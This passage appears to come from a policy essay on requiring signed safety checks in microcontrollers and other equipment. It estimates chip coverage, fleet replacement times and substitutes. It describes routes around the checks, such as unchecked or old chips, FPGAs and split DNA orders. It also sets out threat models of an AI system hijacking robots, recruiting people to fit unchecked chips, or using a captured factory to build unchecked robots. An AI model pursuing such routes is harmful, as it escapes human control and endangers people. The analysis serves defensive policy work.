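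Brokat's success is better evidence than the number of products because it shows that customers switched suppliers. Most of the survey counts products for sale rather than purchases. An American government study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the export limits, paid for part of the survey.

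In 2016 American and British officials were considering whether to require back doors in encryption products. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 such products from 55 countries. It counted 546 from outside the United States, 44% of which were free. The survey also describes how easily some projects can move to other countries. For example, after the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it, versions of it continued in France, Germany and Tanzania.

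Schneier and colleagues argue that a national back-door law would therefore miss its main targets. Careful criminals would switch to foreign products, and most of the people still using the weakened ones would be ordinary users with no particular reason to switch. But the survey did not measure how many people would switch, and the foreign products' marketing rarely mentioned possible American back doors.

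Replacing a microcontroller is harder than replacing an encryption program. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and install it within minutes, whereas a chip needs a fab, a distributor and a compatible circuit board. This gives the leading vendors some protection that software companies did not have. The protection is weakest for chips like the STM32F103, because a buyer can put a replacement on the same board.

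The argument about who would switch vendors applies better here. Most factory owners, who would benefit from the check, would probably keep buying from their usual vendor. Someone planning to misuse a machine would have the strongest reason to look for a chip without the check, and would need only a few.

### Whether Western market access would make Chinese vendors comply

The best counterargument is that Chinese vendors also want to sell abroad. If the EU and the United States required the check in every microcontroller sold there, GigaDevice would have to add it or give up those markets. The company has sales and service teams in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and says it works with international car makers.

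Chinese vendors have often accepted foreign rules that helped them win customers without conflicting with Chinese policy. AutoChips got its ASIL D certificate from a German company. Espressif has had one of its RISC-V chips tested under PSA Certified, and Chinese makers of bank-card chips submit them to the international card networks' tests.

A rule on finished products would affect more Chinese vendors than a rule on chips. China Micro Semicon's direct customers are in China, so a ban on selling its chips in Europe would hardly affect it. But some appliances made in China go to Europe, and their makers would stop buying its chips if European law required a check in every appliance. Chinese car makers would face similar pressure, because exports are a growing part of their business.

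Large exporters might prefer to use the same checked chip everywhere, since testing two versions of a product costs money. But the vendor could spare them the duplicate testing by putting the circuit in every chip and enabling it only in those meant for export. All the chips would have the same silicon, and a fuse blown during chip testing would determine whether the check worked.

Requiring the check for market access would therefore probably put it in most new cars and appliances legally sold in Europe, even those with Chinese microcontrollers. It would have much less effect in China, or in countries without such a rule. It also would not stop a drone builder in Europe from ordering ten chips without the check from a Chinese distributor's website. Each chip weighs well under a gram, and customs officers would have to find them among the millions of small parcels that arrive from China every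 day.

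## How many chips would have to carry the check

Someone building a drone can avoid the check by ordering ten unchecked chips from abroad, no matter how many other drones have it. But an AI system that breaks into a factory's robots over the internet has to work with the chips already inside them, so a mandate could still work against it even if it fails against the drone builder.

To prevent takeovers, the check has to be in a large share of the dangerous machines already in use. To stop people from building new machines, or fitting new controllers to old ones, it has to be in practically every suitable chip they could get.

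### Building a machine from unchecked chips

Infineon sold 2.25 billion microcontrollers in China in 2024, which was 14.5% of the total, so Chinese buyers took about

2.25 billion / 0.145 ≈ 15.5 billion

that year. If 99% of them had carried a check, buyers would still have received some 155 million without one.

A small drone with four propellers typically uses about five microcontrollers, one to fly it and one to drive each motor. A group that wanted 1,000 drones would need 5,000 chips, so 155 million would be enough for 31,000 such groups. To leave only 5,000 unchecked chips a year in China, coverage would have to reach

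1 − 5,000 / 15.5 billion ≈ 99.99997%.

Few if any rules on mass-market products seem to have come close to that. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% would remove 19 of every 20 unchecked chips, but the group would still have far more unchecked chips to choose from than it could use.

### Substitutes for a microcontroller

Even if every new microcontroller had the check, a builder could use something else.

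| Substitute | What it can do instead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Application processor, as in a phone or a Raspberry Pi | Navigate, plan and send commands to motors | Less precise timing, higher price and power use |
| Programmable logic chip (FPGA) | Nearly everything a microcontroller does, often faster | Harder to program, usually more expensive |
| Simple analog circuit | Hold a speed, temperature or pressure steady | Each new task needs a new circuit |
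| Old microcontrollers | Everything they did before | Stocks slowly run down |

Application processors run a full operating system such as Linux, which can interrupt a program at the wrong moment, so they are poor at producing motor pulses but good enough for steering. ArduPilot, a free autopilot that many hobbyists use, runs on some Linux boards as well as on microcontrollers. The builder would still need something else to drive each motor.

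An FPGA can do that job. It contains thousands of logic gates, which the buyer connects by loading a configuration file. Free RISC-V processor designs exist, so the buyer can load one and turn the FPGA into a microcontroller without the check.

Analog circuits are much less flexible than microcontrollers, but a surprising number of machines can run on them. Old parts such as the MC33035 can keep a brushless motor turning by reading its position sensors, without a program. The V-2 rocket of 1944 steered with gyroscopes and an analog computer. Few people could design such a system today, but a pump that only has to run at full speed doesn't need one.

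Old stock is probably the easiest substitute. Vendors ship about 31 billion microcontrollers a year, or more than 150 billion in five years. Chips last for many years in dry packaging, and anyone with a hot-air tool can remove them from scrapped appliances. A group that expected the law could also buy its 5,000 chips early, for about $3,000 at 60 cents each.

A government could extend the mandate to application processors and FPGAs. That would add another set of vendors, whose customers include every phone maker. But a law on new chips could not cover old stock or circuits built from ordinary transistors.

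### Taking over machines already in use

Takeovers are a more promising target, but coverage would grow slowly because machines last a long time. Suppose that the number of machines stays constant, each lasts *L* years, and a share *p* of new ones carry the check. After *t* years, where *t* is no more than *L*, the covered share is

*p* × *t* / *L*.

If machines last 15 years and 80% of new ones carry the check, about 27% of machines in use will have it after five years (0.8 × 5 / 15). Coverage reaches its maximum of 80% only when all the old machines have been replaced.

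Cars last longer than 15 years. The United States had 289 million vehicles in 2024 and registered about 16 million new ones, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). At that pace, replacing them all would take about 18 years. (The 12.8 years in the title is the average age of vehicles still on the road.) Results for Britain are similar. *The closing longevity gap between battery electric vehicles and internal combustion vehicles* (Nguyen-Tien, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the lifespans of different kinds of car from nearly 300 million official vehicle test records. Battery-powered cars last 18.4 years on average and petrol cars about as long, according to LSE's *Battery-powered electric vehicles now match petrol and diesel counterparts for longevity* (2025).

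Nobody measures the lifetime of industrial robots directly. The International Federation of Robotics assumes 12 years in its statistics. Müller (2025) writes in *World Robotics 2025* that a study with manufacturers in 2000 suggested a lifetime closer to 15 years, but that low-cost robots may last less than five.

Grid equipment is replaced even more slowly. Protective relays, for example, detect faults on a power line and trip a circuit breaker. Manufacturers may design a digital relay to last 20 years, and some last longer. According to T&D World's *Research Study*, 55% of electricity companies in a 2016 survey said more than half of their relays had been in service for over 15 years, though a later survey found a lower share. If a company replaces its relays at a steady rate and half of them are over 15 years old, each lasts about 30 years.

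The table applies the formula to these lifetimes, with the check in 80% of new machines.

| Machine | Lifetime (years) | Covered after 5 years | Years until half are covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost robot | 5 | 80% | 3 |
| Industrial robot, IFR's assumption | 12 | 33% | 7.5 |
| Industrial robot, manufacturers' study | 15 | 27% | 9.4 |
| British battery or petrol car | 18.4 | 22% | 11.5 |
| Protective relay, design life | 20 | 20% | 12.5 |
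| Protective relay, implied by the 2016 survey | 30 | 13% | 19 |

Robots would do better than this because their number is growing, so a larger share of them is new. Factories had 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rise of about 7% a year. If installations grow at a rate *g*, the covered share becomes

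*p* × (1 − e^(−*gt*)) / (1 − e^(−*gL*)).

With *g* at 7% and a 12-year life, this gives 42% coverage after five years instead of 33%. Germany's installations grew only 2% a year between 2020 and 2025, and at that rate coverage would reach 36%.

The assumption that 80% of new robots would have the check may be too high. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of those. If China kept the check out of every new robot installed there, at most 41% of new robots worldwide could have it, and coverage after five years would be about 21%. That would matter less to a European government, which is mainly concerned with robots in Europe.

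The law would also take time. At the pace of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law proposed in 2027 would take effect in about 2032, and a quarter of machines that last 15 years would have the check by 2037. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited forecasts that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. If either date is roughly right, most machines will still lack the check when artificial general intelligence arrives.

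### What 27% coverage would prevent

The benefit of partial coverage depends on how many machines the attacker needs. If the harm grows with the number of hijacked machines, 27% coverage prevents roughly 27% of it. But if the attacker needs just one machine and can reach *n* similar ones, the chance that at least one has no check is

1 − *c*ⁿ,

where *c* is the coverage and machines carry the check independently of one another. With 90% coverage and 20 machines within reach, the chance is 88%. With 99% coverage, it falls to 18%. An intruder who can't choose the chips in a machine can often still choose the machine.

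The share of chips with the check can also overstate the share of machines that are safe, because a machine is safe only if every chip that could do serious harm has the check. Suppose each car has four such chips, controlling the brakes, steering, engine and gearbox, and each chip independently has an 80% chance of carrying the check. Then 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of cars would have it in all four. Car makers would probably order checked chips for a whole model, which would bring the figure closer to 80%.

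However, the formula may understate protection against remote attacks. The oldest machines are often the hardest to reach over a network, and an electromechanical relay has no program to hijack. Coverage of machines that an AI system could take over might therefore rise faster than coverage of all machines.

Equipment makers could also add the check to some machines already in use. Many existing controllers have enough memory to verify a signature in software, so a firmware update could give them signed limits. This works only if the chip has secure boot and the maker has turned it on, because otherwise an intruder could restore the old program. Where these conditions are met, an update could protect machines in months rather than the decade that new chips would take. The robot or car maker would issue the update, and the chip vendor might not be involved.

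### Requiring the check only in dangerous equipment

A government could require the check only in certain dangerous machines instead of in every microcontroller. Tegmark and Omohundro lean towards this when they say that every "sensitive" device needs protection. Their examples are DNA synthesisers, military drones and the machines that make AI chips.

Such a list would involve far fewer chips. The world builds roughly 90 million vehicles a year. With four safety-critical controllers in each, they would need about 360 million checked chips, or just over 1% of the microcontrollers that vendors ship. Even with seven controllers each, 600,000 industrial robots would add only 4.2 million. The remaining chips could stay as they are, so toy makers and students would not have to deal with locked ones.

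The list would leave gaps. A farm drone that sprays pesticide could spray something more dangerous, and the danger of a valve depends on what is in the pipe. Governments are also the main buyers of military drones, and they would insist on holding the keys themselves. But for equipment that is easy to define and that regulators already inspect, the list is far more practical than a mandate on all chips.

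### Car brakes and steering

Governments can enforce the check in brake and steering controllers through the car makers, although binding the chip vendors looks ideal, because three firms have more than three-quarters of the car microcontroller market and the chips already need safety certificates. In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell a new model without official approval, and since July 2024 every new car has had to comply with UN Regulation 155, which makes the manufacturer responsible for cyber risks, including those from its suppliers.

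Regulators could add the check to the conditions for approving cars. Car makers would then demand suitable chips, and Infineon, NXP and Renesas would compete to supply them. Unlike a rule on the three vendors, this would also cover imported cars with Chinese controllers. Having few vendors would still help a little, since regulators would have fewer chip designs to examine.

Omohundro likewise expects that manufacturers of self-driving cars will have to supply machine-checkable certificates of their safety analyses. The threats he lists include an attacker who controls several cars at once and blocks roads for extortion.

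That example also shows how little a chip-level check can do on its own. A brake controller could block a command to release the brakes while the driver is pressing the brake pedal, and a steering controller could block a sharp turn at high speed. Neither would prevent a roadblock, because a car can slow down gently and stop across two lanes without breaking either limit. Some other system would have to detect that many cars were stopping in the wrong places.

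### DNA synthesisers

A DNA synthesiser builds a strand by adding one of four chemical bases at a time. In a common design, a controller opens a different valve for each base, so the order the valves open in determines the sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to run only with a proof of safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists don't even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

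A signature avoids the need for a proof. A screening service would compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and sign it if it found no match. The controller would verify the signature and then open the valves only in the approved order. This check would fit easily in a small chip. Each base takes two bits, so a 200-base strand needs 50 bytes. The screening service would still miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in its database.

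The United States has started to regulate DNA synthesis without involving chips. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that a policy announced on 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. This used to be voluntary, and the new requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

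The policy has the same gaps as a partial chip mandate. It covers only new machines, and it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that people could misuse the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. She also points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

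Another gap, according to Kevin Esvelt of MIT, is that suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. As with the drone builder, no single purchase looks suspicious.

The policy does not cover buyers without federal money. Congress could extend it to them, and the text for such a law already exists, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will start to screen every customer anyway. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States. Britain, the EU and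 New Zealand are working on their own rules.

A rule on synthesisers is much more likely to work than a rule on microcontrollers. Benchtop machines are expensive, come from specialist companies and need a steady supply of special chemicals, so someone can keep track of who owns them. An owner could connect the valves to an unchecked controller, but would have to understand the machine well enough to make it work again. A skilled team could also build a synthesiser from scratch, and the chip would be one of the easiest parts to get. In 2004, researchers at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle published plans for an inkjet DNA synthesiser that other laboratories could build.

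In both cases, the equipment maker is a better target for regulation than the chip vendor. The maker knows what the machine does and can write the limits, and it already deals with a regulator or could easily do so. It can also buy chips from any vendor that meets the standard, so it makes little difference how concentrated the chip market is.

### Which attackers partial coverage would slow

Supporters of partial coverage can reply that an avoidable check might still be enough if avoiding it cost money, took time or attracted attention. Experts on DNA synthesis make this argument about the new American policy. Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder despite its gaps. He also thinks skilled people working alone would find it harder to get dangerous sequences if suppliers screened everyone.

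The reply is strongest for an AI system that can act only over a network. Such a system can't replace chips itself, so it has to find machines without the check or persuade people to buy and fit new chips. Any of those people could become suspicious and report it. This becomes more likely as more existing machines have the check, which is a good reason to want 50% coverage even if 100% is out of reach.

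It also holds for many people acting on impulse or with little skill. They would probably use a ready-made drone, which would have the check by default if the law covered drone makers. Some would give up or make mistakes while trying to modify the drone. AI systems that explain each step will lower this barrier.

Higher prices for unchecked microcontrollers would add little to the costs of an organised group building its own drones. If each drone costs $500 and the price of an unchecked chip rises tenfold, from 60 cents to $6, using five of them would add $27 per drone, or about 5%. The group might also have to wait a few weeks for the chips to arrive and for someone to adapt the software.

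The purchase would not attract attention either. If ordinary buyers in China still took 155 million unchecked chips a year, an order for 5,000 would be 1/31,000 of that total. Buying unchecked chips would look suspicious only after nearly all honest customers had stopped, and they have little reason to stop. DNA synthesisers are different because a supplier with few customers can ask each one what the machine is for.

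Partial coverage would do almost nothing against a government that can make its own microcontrollers or buy them from China.

An AI system that took over a robot factory would have a similar advantage, because it could decide which chips went into the new robots. Even if the factory's existing robots all carried the check and obeyed every limit on speed and force, they could still assemble a robot without the check.
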